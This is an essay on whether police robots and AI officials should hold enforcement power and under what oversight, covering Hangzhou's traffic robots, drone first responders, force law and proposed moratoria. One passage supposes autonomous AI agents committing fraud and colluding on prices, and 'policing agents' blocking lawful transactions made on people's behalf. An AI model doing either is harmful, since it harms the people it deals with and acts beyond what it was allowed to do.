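# Should Robots Be Trusted as Police or Governors, and Under What Oversight?

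## What police robots and AI officials do today

A police robot is a machine that police use in their work and that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts in the physical world. Whether such machines should hold power over people, long a subject for fiction and legal theory, is now a practical question. On 1 May 2026 the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty at key junctions. Other Chinese cities run similar machines, and Singapore plans to have humanoids working beside its officers by 2028. The Hangzhou robots cannot arrest anyone, but they carry out other steps in enforcing the law. They watch people, tell them when they have broken a rule and report those who carry on.

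The definition of a robot comes from *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, which surveys police practice and proposes a way to regulate it. They adopt what robotics scholars call the "sense-think-act" paradigm because it is broad enough to cover both a remotely flown drone and a humanoid on patrol. It excludes software without a body. An AI official is an AI system that holds a public office or has the power to make binding public decisions. An AI governor is an AI official with general authority over a population.

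Enforcement power is the legal authority to compel people through orders, stops, fines, arrest or force. The law determines whether a machine has this power, regardless of what the machine can physically do. A machine could be authorized to issue fines even if it had no arms, and a robot heavy enough to block a cyclist's path might have no legal authority to do so.

Trust, the willingness to rely on something, also differs from trustworthiness, the quality of deserving that reliance. Chen Sanchuan, a Hangzhou traffic officer, told a local newspaper that people accept the robots' reminders more readily than those of human officers because the reminders are objective and direct (Kok, 2026, *Could 'robo-cops' replace some traffic police roles in China?*). If Chen is right, riders in Hangzhou trust the robots, but that does not show that the robots single out the right riders. Distrust can be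 just as poorly founded. Shanghai's traffic robots unsettled a number of people at night, when blue lamps in the base light their lifelike faces from below (HK01, *上海人形交警機械人街頭巡邏 夜間藍光嚇到網民*), but the lamps do not affect how well the robots interpret traffic at a junction.

### Levels of autonomy

Isaacs and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. Three levels on this spectrum matter most.

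In teleoperation, a human steers the machine. In March 2024, the Massachusetts State Police bomb squad sent a robot dog to an incident in Barnstable, where an armed assailant shot it three times. Officers controlled it remotely, without AI, according to GBH's *How AI-powered robots in law enforcement could become a tool for supercharging* (2024). Some teleoperated robots give their operators limited help, such as preventing collisions or managing the grip of a mechanical hand.

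Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts while a human watches and can step in. The Hangzhou robots work this way. They move between pre-set positions at a junction without remote control, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (AsiaOne, 2026, carrying a Reuters report).

A fully autonomous machine pursues its goal without a human watching it. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of patrol robots that an operator can set to make their rounds with no human supervision. In 2023, the New York City Police Department announced that the K5, a patrol robot made by Knightscope, would autonomously patrol Times Square and its subway station.

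A robot may sit at different points on this spectrum for different tasks, which helps explain why some descriptions of the Chinese machines conflict. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, judged in April 2026 that China's humanoid robots were still mostly pre-programmed or teleoperated and seldom acted autonomously, as Kok reported. SUPCON Information, which makes the Hangzhou robots, calls them autonomous. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a robot that rolls between fixed positions and repeats a fixed set of gestures shows little independence in its movements, but no person takes part in the decision when it classifies a passing rider as an offender and speaks to that rider. For questions about legal power, autonomy in identifying and addressing offenders matters far more than autonomy in movement.

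### Four police functions

Isaacs and colleagues argue that evaluating police robots in the abstract makes little sense because police work consists of different jobs. They divide it into four functions.

First response means answering calls for help, from broken-down vehicles to violent emergencies. Police in Chula Vista, California, have launched drones from the roof of their headquarters since 2018. The drones stream video to an operations centre, where staff fly them and tell officers still on their way what they see. By 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls.

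Law enforcement covers detecting and pursuing rule-breaking, from serious felonies to parking violations. Most of the examples in the survey concern small offences. Police in Singapore used robots against smoking in prohibited areas, and police in Tunisia used them to enforce a curfew during the pandemic. Some of these robots are little more than moving cameras, while others carry software that reads number plates or recognises faces, so they can link an offence to a named person.

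Police have rarely used robots to apply force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. Outside the United States, police have fitted robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

In proactive patrol, officers or machines move through an area without being called, to show that police are present and to deter crime, often in places with a record of it. Patrol robots such as the K5 do this work, as do drones that fly pre-set routes. A patrol mainly adds surveillance of everyone who passes, including people not suspected of anything.

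### The Hangzhou traffic robots

The Hangzhou robot is the best documented current deployment, and it does almost entirely the most minor kind of law enforcement. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, wears a police cap and a reflective vest, and travels on four wheels. Development began in June 2025. The team, whose key members included an IT officer from the city's traffic police, studied 28 junctions and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

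The robot directs traffic with eight standard police gestures, timed to the signals, and uses a language model to answer questions about routes. Cameras and radar detect e-bike riders who don't wear helmets, carry passengers illegally or stop beyond the line, and pedestrians who cross against the signal. The robot then identifies the person by clothing ("the gentleman in black") and asks them aloud to correct the violation. If they don't do so after three reminders, the system records the violation and sends the record to an early warning centre run by the traffic police.

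The robot has no gun and no power of arrest, and it cannot force a rider who ignores it to stop. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that enforcement stays with human officers. Global Times' *China's first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026) lists action against serious violations among those officers' duties. The record the robot forwards deserves more attention than its lack of a gun. According to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026), that record goes to a central command for further action, so the robot already selects which people come to the attention of those with enforcement power.

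Nearly all the performance figures come from the police or the manufacturer. From 1 May to mid-September 2026, the robots issued more than 230,000 reminders about traffic violations and helped members of the public more than 11,000 times, according to Hangzhou Public Security Bureau data reported by LaPresse (2026). The bureau also says the robots relieve 30 to 50 per cent of the pressure on police at main junctions in peak hours. Neither LaPresse nor the local report *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位"交警"又有新技能* (骆 and 李, 2026) gives a method for that estimate.

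The count of reminders measures the robots' activity, and it is hard to infer more from it. During the first three days, which fell in a national holiday, the robots issued 11,897 warnings, or one for every minute and 43 seconds that a robot worked. Over the whole period, if all 15 robots worked every day for the nine hours that 骆 and 李 report, each robot averaged roughly one every five minutes. The lower rate may mean that riders learned to stop behind the line, that the holiday crowds went home, or that some of the robots spent days off the street.

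In August, SUPCON said that the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and had helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify the figures, and the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Without a comparison with junctions that had no robot, even accurate figures would not show that the robots caused the fall.

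The company also says that violation recognition is more than 95 per cent accurate, but concedes that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors. A single accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from missed violations. If, for illustration, one reminder in twenty was mistaken, about 11,500 of the 230,000 would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. A mistaken spoken reminder is a small nuisance, but issuing fines with the same error rate would be a serious injustice. This is one reason why evidence from reminders does not justify stronger powers.

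The robots are also starting to move more independently. *"杭警智行"交管机器人升级版上岗* (王 and 李, 2026) describes a September upgrade that lets them turn to watch several sides of a junction, plan their own routes, stop for obstacles and obey the signals at crossings. The police expect to progress gradually towards their stated aim of round-the-clock autonomous patrol. On 1 November a different model, the two-legged Hangxing No. 2 from DEEP Robotics, patrolled and gave traffic warnings at the Hangzhou Marathon, according to *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026). SUPCON said in August that nearly 50 of its own robots were at work in about eight cities, and that it expected close to 200 by the end of the year.

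### Other deployments in China, and Singapore's plans

Hangzhou had China's first robot squad, but individual robots were in use earlier. A robot badged "Intelligent Police Unit R001" was on the road in Wuhu, in Anhui province, by 10 January 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026), it directs vehicles with gestures, identifies certain violations and issues voice warnings. On that description, it does not stop, fine or arrest anyone. The same is true of the robots that began directing traffic in Kashgar and Ordos on 1 May.

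Shenzhen uses a wider range of police robots than Hangzhou and gives them more demanding tasks. In July 2026 the police of the Bantian subdistrict opened a robot police station. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) lists its equipment as humanoids, wheeled patrol robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars, together with smart glasses and smart police cars for the officers. The robots patrol on their own while commanders watch live video on a large screen and give orders, so this too is supervised autonomy. Their tasks include finding missing people, responding to emergencies and recognising abnormal behaviour. Recognising abnormal behaviour requires a different kind of judgement from anything in Hangzhou, such as checking whether a rider is wearing a helmet, because no statute defines what is abnormal and the answer depends on what the developers or the police have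 trained the software to flag. The published duties include no power to stop, search, fine or arrest anyone the software flags.

Shenzhen's traffic police introduced a separate fleet in the same month. Driverless inspection cars and robot dogs automatically record violations on the roads around one large junction, other robots tell illegally parked drivers to move, and drones that cover nearly all of two districts gather evidence from the air. 覃 (2026), in *从单一装备到"成建制战队"，深圳交警正式启用"机警战队"*, presents the fleet as the start of an unmanned enforcement system. In practice the fleet detects and documents violations, and the report does not describe any of the machines deciding a penalty. The authorities have also suggested wider duties. In March, 星岛头条's *深圳AI机械交警当值 繁忙时间路上指挥交通* (2026) reported that future versions of a Bantian traffic robot might assist with first-stage alcohol screening and the initial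 handling of accident scenes. Police can ordinarily require a driver to take an alcohol test, so a robot that carried one out would be much closer to having enforcement power than a robot that talks about helmets.

The most explicit division of work between robot and officer was in a May 2026 pilot in Shanghai's Pudong district. It concerned urban management, the branch of Chinese city government that regulates street trading and shopfronts. A drone system detected a violation by a street merchant and alerted patrol officers and a humanoid robot, the Lingxi X2. The robot explained the regulations and answered the merchant's questions, while the officers assessed the situation and enforced the law. Global Times (2026) took this account largely from AgiBot, the robot's manufacturer, which also says that merchants accept this style of communication more readily. A Pudong official said more cautiously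 that the bureau would look at practical performance before adding more robots. The robot had no authority over the merchant, but a wrong explanation of the law could still mislead someone.

Singapore's plans are at an earlier stage. On 30 September 2026 the government opened a centre for humanoid robots in public safety, to which it has committed about S$100 million. It aims by 2028 to have a first humanoid working beside officers of the Home Team, which includes the country's police, prison, civil defence and related services. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* describes the police prototype as a remote-controlled robot that can kneel to examine the scene of an explosion. Other prototypes would handle hazardous materials, restock ambulances and search prison cells for contraband. Edwin Tong, the minister who opened the centre, said that the robots would support officers,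 not replace them, and that people would still do the work that calls for empathy and judgement, according to The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*. No part of the plan gives a robot enforcement power. The cell search comes closest, since a prisoner cannot refuse the intrusion, but the authority for it would remain with the prison service.

### The legal standards for police force

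Two legal standards for the use of force, both written for human officers, keep coming up in arguments about whether a robot could ever lawfully go further.

The first is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a United Nations congress on crime adopted in 1990. The Principles are guidance to states, not a treaty, and they rest on two tests. Necessity means that officers may use force only when non-violent means have failed or have no prospect of working. Proportionality means that the force must match the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. A necessary act can therefore still be unlawful. Shooting a fleeing shoplifter, for example, would be out of all proportion to the offence even if it were the only way to stop the theft. The Principles permit intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

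Under American law, any force police use must be "objectively reasonable". The Supreme Court set this standard in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), after police injured Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man whose hurried exit from a shop had made an officer suspicious. A court must judge the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, using only what the officer knew at the time. It considers how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or trying to flee. It does not consider the officer's motives. The standard allows for split-second decisions. It does not generally require officers to use the least forceful means available, and in that respect it is looser than the UN test of necessity.

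It is unclear how either standard applies when a robot takes the officer's place. A robot has no life to defend, which removes one of the most common justifications for police force, and its operator may be far from any danger. After the Dallas killing, Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, asked: "What does 'objectively reasonable' lethal robotic force look like?" In the same remarks, reproduced by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, Joh observed that the law assumes human decisions about immediate human threats.

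### AI officials and the positions in dispute

AI officials have no physical body, but they raise the same question about power as police robots because an AI system in public office could make binding decisions on contracts, benefits or rules. The best-known example is Diella, an AI system that Albania's government gave the title of minister in 2025.

Supporters of machine police argue that robots could enforce the law more fairly and with less violence than people do, and that they should gain enforcement power as they prove capable of using it. People who take a middle position welcome robots that search, watch and warn, but would not let them use force. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, holds a version of this view and calls for a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force by robots, partly because American policing lacks effective oversight. Opponents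 of machine enforcement want humans to make every decision to compel a person, however capable the machine. There is a separate dispute over whether an AI system should be allowed to hold public office or only to advise the people who do.

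## The case for machine police

Supporters of giving machines enforcement power point to the failings of human officers, who get frightened and tired and treat some people worse than others. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait before using force. It can also apply the same rule to everyone, go where an officer would be in danger, and record what it senses and does. Some supporters add that AI systems may soon commit offences among themselves too quickly for human police to stop. Evidence supports parts of this case, but nearly all of it comes from machines with no power to compel anyone.

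### Robots as deputies

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014) makes the most ambitious version of this case in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*. Most of the paper is about war, but he opens by arguing that societies should automate the administration and enforcement of law as far as they can.

MacIntosh argues that the purpose of the rule of law is for people to live under principles that apply impartially and benefit everyone. Human administrators keep falling short of this because they are biased, they tire, their resolve weakens, and they cannot fully work out what their own principles imply. Engineers cannot redesign people, but they could design robots without these faults. MacIntosh concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to administer it.

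Many people object that a human should make the final decision to harm someone. MacIntosh replies that societies already leave such decisions to agents they do not directly control. A police chief cannot control each encounter an officer has on patrol, so the chief picks a competent officer and sets rules. Sending a robot is much the same. The robot also would not have to master all of morality, because societies divide the work. Police decide whom to arrest, judges decide guilt and legislators write the laws, so a robot needs competence only in its own role.

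On this view, whether a decision is right matters more than who makes it. A human who can call off a machine at the last moment may do so for a bad reason, such as squeamishness about a justified act, and the radio link that makes the recall possible also gives hackers a way in. This reasoning suits a missile better than a patrol, because it depends on whoever launches the machine already knowing enough, and police often set out on a mistaken report. MacIntosh makes some allowance for this, arguing that the machine should keep reconsidering where new facts could change the right decision, and that it could do so without a human if it could detect the change.

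The comparison with a deputy is weakest after a mistake. A court can try an officer who kills the wrong person but not a robot that does the same, which may leave a "responsibility gap" in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm. MacIntosh argues that a device should be held responsible for its own acts only when it can choose its own goals and justify its choices to others. Until then, responsibility stays with its makers and the people who deploy it.

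### Force without fear

Reason magazine (2020) illustrates the argument from fear with the killing of Philando Castile, whom officer Jeronimo Yanez shot in a car in Minnesota in 2016. A robot approaching the car would not have feared for its life, so it would not have fired unless someone had programmed it to.

MacIntosh makes the moral argument that a robot without interests of its own cannot claim self-defence, so society can ask it to respond to threats with more patience than it could reasonably ask of a vulnerable person. But MacIntosh also argues that robots are expensive and losing one may lead to deaths later, so there may be good reason to let a robot defend itself. A police force that accepted this second argument would give up much of the benefit of using robots, because they would then use force to protect themselves, as human officers do.

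Robots that officers control from a distance might bring the same benefit. Isaacs and colleagues cite Simmons (2020), *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, among other sources for the view that officers would use force more judiciously from a distance, because fear and stress would not impair their judgement. They could hold their fire while a situation was ambiguous and give negotiators time to arrive. They could also choose milder weapons. A Taser works only at fairly close range, so officers facing an armed person often cannot use one, but a robot could carry it closer.

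Although working through a screen can remove an operator's fear, Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. They quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to a video game. When several people watch the same feed and share the decision, each may feel less responsible for it, but calmer members of the group may also restrain a hasty one. Police have used armed robots too rarely for experience to show whether remote operation makes them more or less likely to use force.

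MacIntosh responds to the related worry that robots will make violence too easy by blaming careless violence on people's failure to picture the consequences, lax policies, or the lack of a free press to show the public what happened. MacIntosh adds that force can also be too hard to use, so that people who need protection go without it because nobody will risk lives for them. This reply has some merit, but a remote operator may find it harder to picture the consequences.

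Freedom from fear does not prevent error either. Reason itself objects that programming can be bad and that the argument assumes perfect ethics and execution. A fearless robot that mistakes a phone for a gun can wait, but whether it does depends on the rule the police have given it. American law does not clearly supply that rule. Wanebo (2019), writing about the Dallas killing, argues that the test in *Graham v. Connor* is inadequate when police use force remotely. The test assumes an officer on the scene, but a robot's operator may be elsewhere.

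### Sending a machine into danger

The least disputed advantage of police robots is that they can keep officers away from danger, as bomb disposal robots already do. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Joh adds that suspects may benefit too, if robots help police search, detain and arrest them more safely.

The closest thing to a test of a robot confronting an attacker took place in virtual reality. McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, compared 150 men who played a school shooter in a simulation of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre in Colorado. The participants, whose average age was 23.5, had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled characters as they could. For 120 of them, two unarmed robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way. An aggressive robot raced to where a model predicted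 the shooter would be five seconds later, while a passive one followed five metres behind. The aggressive robots used either no distractions, a siren and flashing lights, or a siren, lights and smoke. The passive robots used all three distractions.

Without a robot, participants shot an average of 35.2 characters. The average fell to 18.8 against aggressive robots with lights, siren and smoke, a reduction of 46.6 per cent that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all the robot groups, the average fell by 25.5 per cent, but after correction that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Smoke seems to have mattered most, since adding only lights and a siren to an aggressive robot made no significant difference. The aggressive approach was not clearly more effective than the passive one.

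The experiment favoured the robots, which had no sensor errors or delays and always knew where the shooter was. It did not test what would happen if a shooter learned to ignore the robots or destroyed them, or whether smoke would slow people trying to escape. McClurg and Wagner also describe the group without robots as coming from an earlier study, in which case participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot. The result suggests that an unarmed robot could slow a shooter down, which is a reason to send robots into danger but not to arm them or let them arrest anyone.

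Taking officers out of danger also weakens the legal basis for some of their powers. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that officers who stop someone may in some circumstances pat that person down for weapons. The justification is the officers' safety, which is much less of a concern when they send a robot. The Policing Project therefore proposes that police should not use robots to make physical contact in a search for weapons or contraband, except to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury. On this reasoning, a robot should have fewer powers than the officer it replaces.

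### One rule for everyone

Human officers have discretion over whom to stop, and they use it unevenly. Isaacs and colleagues note that police in the United States are more likely to stop, search and arrest Black people, and more likely to arrest them for drug offences that white people also commit. A robot could have much less discretion, because a city could program it to stop every driver who commits a moving violation, or none.

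Robots that replace biased officers can still be biased by their data. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a robot that enforces traffic law where it predicts the most violations. If the predictions come from past enforcement records, they may reflect where officers have chosen to look rather than where people drive worst. The robot then returns to those streets and adds to their enforcement records.

Even a robot with no bias in its software can produce unequal results, because someone decides where to send it. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of traffic offences, and police send three robots to the first and one to the second. Police may record about three times as many offences in the first, although every robot applies the same rule. Isaacs and colleagues expect something like this to happen unless policy prevents it, since police already use surveillance technology disproportionately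 in poorer areas and communities of colour. Discretion would move from officers on the street to the people who write the software and plan the deployments. That could still be an improvement, because a city can inspect and change a deployment plan more easily than the habits of a thousand officers. However, a machine that stopped every offender would come close to perfect enforcement, in which every breach is detected and punished, and legislators did not foresee this when they wrote the laws.

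MacIntosh ends by questioning whether law consists of rules that a machine could apply in this way. Some people see laws as unambiguous rules that officials should apply literally. Others think the rules are inherently ambiguous, and that law is a continuing argument about what they require in each case. If law is an argument, machines might still handle simple parts of it, such as parking enforcement, and MacIntosh thinks they might manage more. A hard case usually has several plausible readings. If a machine picked one at random and compiled legal support for it, people who did not know how it had chosen might find the verdict acceptable. But such a machine could treat like cases differently, and unequal treatment was one of the faults that made automation attractive.

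MacIntosh defends autonomous weapons only if most of their users can be expected to belong to a just system, one that redresses grievances and offers work, education and care as well as using force. If the same condition holds for policing, a police force with a long record of discrimination is a poor candidate for automation, even though the people it polices have the most to gain from impartial officers.

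### Fewer encounters with officers

One argument for machine police is based on police reform and makes no claim about the nature of law. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) observe that reducing face-to-face encounters should reduce the misconduct that occurs in them, and they propose that robots take over some of these encounters. They cite research by Gabriel Schwartz and Jaquelyn Jahn, who found that American police were more than three times as likely to kill Black people as white people. Hamilton and Shackelford expect well-managed robots to be more objective, but they warn that unethical use could allow new forms of abuse, and they list 25 subjects that a model regulation should cover. A follow-up, *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026), extends the argument to other countries and names responsible use, accountability and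 openness as its core values.

Some of the killings that Hamilton and Shackelford describe support the proposal better than others. In 2024, Chicago officers stopped Dexter Reed, reportedly over a seat belt. Reed shot one of them in the forearm, and the police fired as many as 96 bullets, killing him. A camera and a mailed fine could have replaced that stop. Sonya Massey, by contrast, had called the police because she suspected a prowler near her home in Illinois, and a sheriff's deputy then shot her in her kitchen. A robot might have searched for the prowler first, but a reform that only reduced contact with police would have left her without the help she had asked for.

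Drones provide the best evidence that machines can prevent some encounters. About 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments were flying them by late 2024, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). Chula Vista has the longest record of sending drones to emergency calls. Isaacs and colleagues report older figures from the city, where drones responded to life-threatening calls in an average of 3.9 minutes and ground units in 6.3. For less urgent calls, the averages were 6.2 and 10.5 minutes. In October 2025, Axios reported response times of four to five minutes for drones and six to nine for officers.

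The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced in May that the programme had passed 25,000 missions. It gives an average drone response time of 96.98 seconds, but this covers only the 17,170 missions on which a drone arrived before patrol officers, so it leaves out the slower flights. In earlier figures from the City of Chula Vista, the average was 92.75 seconds when the drone arrived first and 110.16 seconds overall. The averages in minutes may count from an earlier point, so they do not show that the drones have become faster. The department also says that patrol officers did not need to attend 4,629 times because of a drone, or on nearly one mission in five.

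In a trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, drone pilots decided in a similar proportion of deployments, 19.5 per cent, that nobody needed to attend in person. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer, completed the trial, which the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls the world's first randomised controlled trial of drones as first responders. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the police sent drones on 652 missions. The drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after a call, against 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Response times also improved on calls where the police used no drone, probably because officers had fewer calls to answer.

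These figures show that drones spare officers some trips. They show much less clearly that drones reduce force or misconduct, since the calls pilots can close from the air may be those least likely to end in violence. Mourtgos left the effect on force to a further study. In a February 2026 evidence review for the city of Berkeley, CLJC accepted that drones arrive faster but classed the evidence on de-escalation and force as anecdotal. It found no peer-reviewed study showing that drones reduce crime. The San Francisco Police Department's *Trial Phoenix* (2026) describes a study planned for April to September, but that study concerns service on lower-priority calls, so it is also unlikely to settle whether drones reduce force.

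Two anecdotes suggest how a drone might prevent a shooting. In Chula Vista in 2019, witnesses reported a man waving a gun, and a drone operator saw him light a cigarette with it. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a drone reached a reported bow-and-arrow attacker in 57 seconds. It showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing drivers, and police downgraded their response, according to WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026). In both cases, officers learned before they arrived that the first report was wrong. But people flew the drones and decided what to do, so the cases support giving officers better information and offer little evidence about machines that make decisions.

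Patrol robots could instead increase the number of encounters. Simmons and other scholars predict that one officer could eventually supervise dozens of them, which would make patrols much cheaper and might lead police to run many more. The Hangzhou robots' 230,000 reminders were also encounters, most of which officers would probably never have made. A machine can replace an officer only if people obey it, since otherwise an officer still has to come. Research on obedience to robots has had mixed results. In one experiment that McClurg and Wagner review, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered.

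Supporters of patrol robots say that the machines' presence deters crime. The most striking figures come from Knightscope, which claims that after police in Huntington Park, California, began using its K5 robots, calls for service fell by 10 per cent, crime reports by 46 per cent and citations by 68 per cent, while arrests rose by 27 per cent. Isaacs and colleagues give good reasons to doubt these figures. They come from the vendor, and nobody has shown how a patrol robot could nearly halve crime reports. The city's police chief could point to few arrests that resulted from the K5, although the robot had helped to investigate people who tipped it over or vandalised it. Percentages can also mislead when the area is small, since a few incidents may produce a large change. Like the figures from Hangzhou, these lack a comparison with similar places that had no robot.

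### A record of every decision

Recordings have already changed what the public knows about police violence. Hamilton and Shackelford describe the death of Roger Fortson, an American airman whom Florida deputies killed in 2024 after going to the wrong apartment. Body camera footage showed that they fired before telling Fortson to drop the gun he was holding. A robot could leave a fuller record than a body camera, because its software can log what each sensor detected, what the operator ordered and when the machine acted. With a human officer, investigators have to rely on the officer's memory of what he or she perceived.

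Such a log would help most with a teleoperated robot, where it shows what the operator saw and ordered. When the software makes the decision, the log may show its inputs and outputs without giving a reason that a court could assess. MacIntosh treats the ability to justify a decision and respond to challenges as part of what makes an agent accountable, but a list of sensor readings provides neither a justification nor a response.

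The public also needs access to the record. Chula Vista publishes a map and a short explanation of each drone flight, and Montgomery County discloses its flight paths, so residents can find out why a drone passed over their street, but not what its camera recorded. Fuller records would make a police machine easier to hold to account, but the sensors that collect them would also increase surveillance of everyone it passes. Isaacs and colleagues point out that number-plate data gathered over time can reveal where a person worships or receives medical treatment. They also report that Reid (2017), in *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers*, foresaw patrol robots that would combine location data, nearby security cameras, thermal imaging and facial recognition.

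### Offences among AI agents

All these arguments concern machines that police people. In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025) considers a society in which AI agents, programs that plan and act with some independence, also interact with one another. Such agents could commit fraud, attack computer systems or fix prices without any human taking part. Price-setting algorithms have already been at the centre of collusion scandals. Campedelli expects digital offences to change first, since robbery and assault would require AI agents with bodies.

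Human police may be too slow to intervene in such cases. Campedelli therefore raises what he calls the provocative possibility of "policing agents" that would watch other AI systems in real time and step in when their behaviour crossed a preset threshold. Security software already works similarly, detecting and neutralising malicious programs faster than a human operator could respond. Developers might build the monitoring into AI systems, or test agents under controlled conditions before release.

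Speed is probably the best argument for letting a machine act before a human has reviewed the case, but it justifies only limited powers. It is a reason to let software block a fraudulent payment at once, but not to let software decide guilt or the penalty, which a court can do later. It also does not justify robots on the street, because the offences and the response would both take place inside computer networks.

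Campedelli is cautious about the proposal because the opacity of many AI systems makes harmful behaviour hard to define, police could abuse the new surveillance powers, and the work would probably require oversight across national borders. He suggests that policing agents might respond to patterns of risk or "deviance", a term that his paper also applies to behaviour that breaks no law but departs from technical, social or ethical expectations. Such an agent could stop transactions that no law prohibits, including those that another agent was making on a person's behalf.

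## The case for robots that assist police but never use force

People who take the middle position want to keep the benefits of drones and bomb disposal robots without letting any robot use force. They would let robots observe people, pass on information and search dangerous places, but not injure, restrain or threaten anyone. Officers who act on a robot's information would keep all their current powers.

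### The proposed moratorium

The Policing Project has written this position into a proposed moratorium that a legislature could adopt. The first clause would forbid police to equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person. The second would forbid them to use a robot, or anything it carries, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause death or injury, which could include driving an unarmed robot into someone. The third would forbid them to use a robot to physically threaten anyone, for example by advancing a heavy machine towards a suspect to make him surrender.

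A separate rule covers contact that is not meant as force. A robot should not deliberately touch people without their consent, push an object against them or block their way, except to protect them during a search and rescue operation or to keep people away from a hazard.

The Policing Project gives two reasons for the moratorium. American police lack effective oversight, and the law often shields them from liability for wrongdoing, which makes robotic force unreasonably risky for now. Researchers also know too little about how such robots would affect people and their rights. The moratorium could therefore last until a task force has completed a study. It would review the armed robots on the market, consult the communities most likely to face them, develop suitable standards for force, and propose legal changes, such as ending immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury.

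A study could address the second reason but not the first. If the legislature ignored a task force recommendation to end immunity, the end of the moratorium would leave police with armed robots and the same weak oversight. A legislature that accepts both reasons should make the end of the moratorium depend on the reforms as well as the research.

Supporters disagree about whether the ban should ever end. Max Isaacs, who directs technology law and policy at the Policing Project, says arming a robot might be appropriate in some scenario but the evidence doesn't yet support it, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes every weapon on a police robot, from bullets to tear gas, whether a person or software controls it. Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for that view, and they rule out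 autonomous weapons altogether.

### Dallas, San Francisco and the Taser drone

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five Dallas police officers, wounded several more and barricaded himself in a building. After negotiations broke down, police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a Remotec F-5, a robot built for bomb disposal, and detonated it to kill him. Joh stresses in *Policing Police Robots* that officers steered the robot remotely and that it could not make its own decisions. The police chief, David Brown, said police saw no other option. Governing reports that a grand jury later found the decision justified. According to the Policing Project, American police have not used a robot to kill anyone since.

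Dallas shows why a ban on buying armed robots would not be enough. Police there improvised a weapon from ordinary equipment, and local departments already owned hundreds of robots, most of them for bomb disposal. The moratorium's second clause would cover such improvisation because it applies to what police do with a robot, whatever it was designed for.

Force short of killing may be a better guide to what comes next. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, though it wasn't built to arrest people. The moratorium would forbid pinning a suspect this way, and probably the tear gas as well.

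In 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would let police use robots to kill in certain circumstances, although EFF had called the idea spectacularly dangerous (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, Associated Press). After a public backlash, the supervisors reversed their decision in early December and banned such uses. Police in nearby Oakland had also sought permission for a lethal robot that year, but backed down in October. In June 2026, EFF still described San Francisco as the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, but argued that other cities should go further. It said a sound policy would cover drones as well as ground robots, and pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers as well as lethal weapons.

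Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings. Its own AI ethics board rejected the proposal, citing the same failures of oversight and liability that the Policing Project relies on. According to Isaacs and colleagues, Axon paused development but made clear that it had not dropped the idea. It later bought a firm whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five blasts of 165 decibels, louder than a handgun shot, which reaches about 140.

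EFF still described the Taser drone as paused in June 2026, but another company was pursuing a similar idea. Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes that autumn in schools in Georgia and Florida, with drones designed to swarm a gunman, crash into him and shoot irritants at him. EFF objects that a gunman might fire at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it, and that the demonstrations it has seen used stationary mannequins. A rule that applies only to police might not cover these drones, because a company is bringing them into schools.

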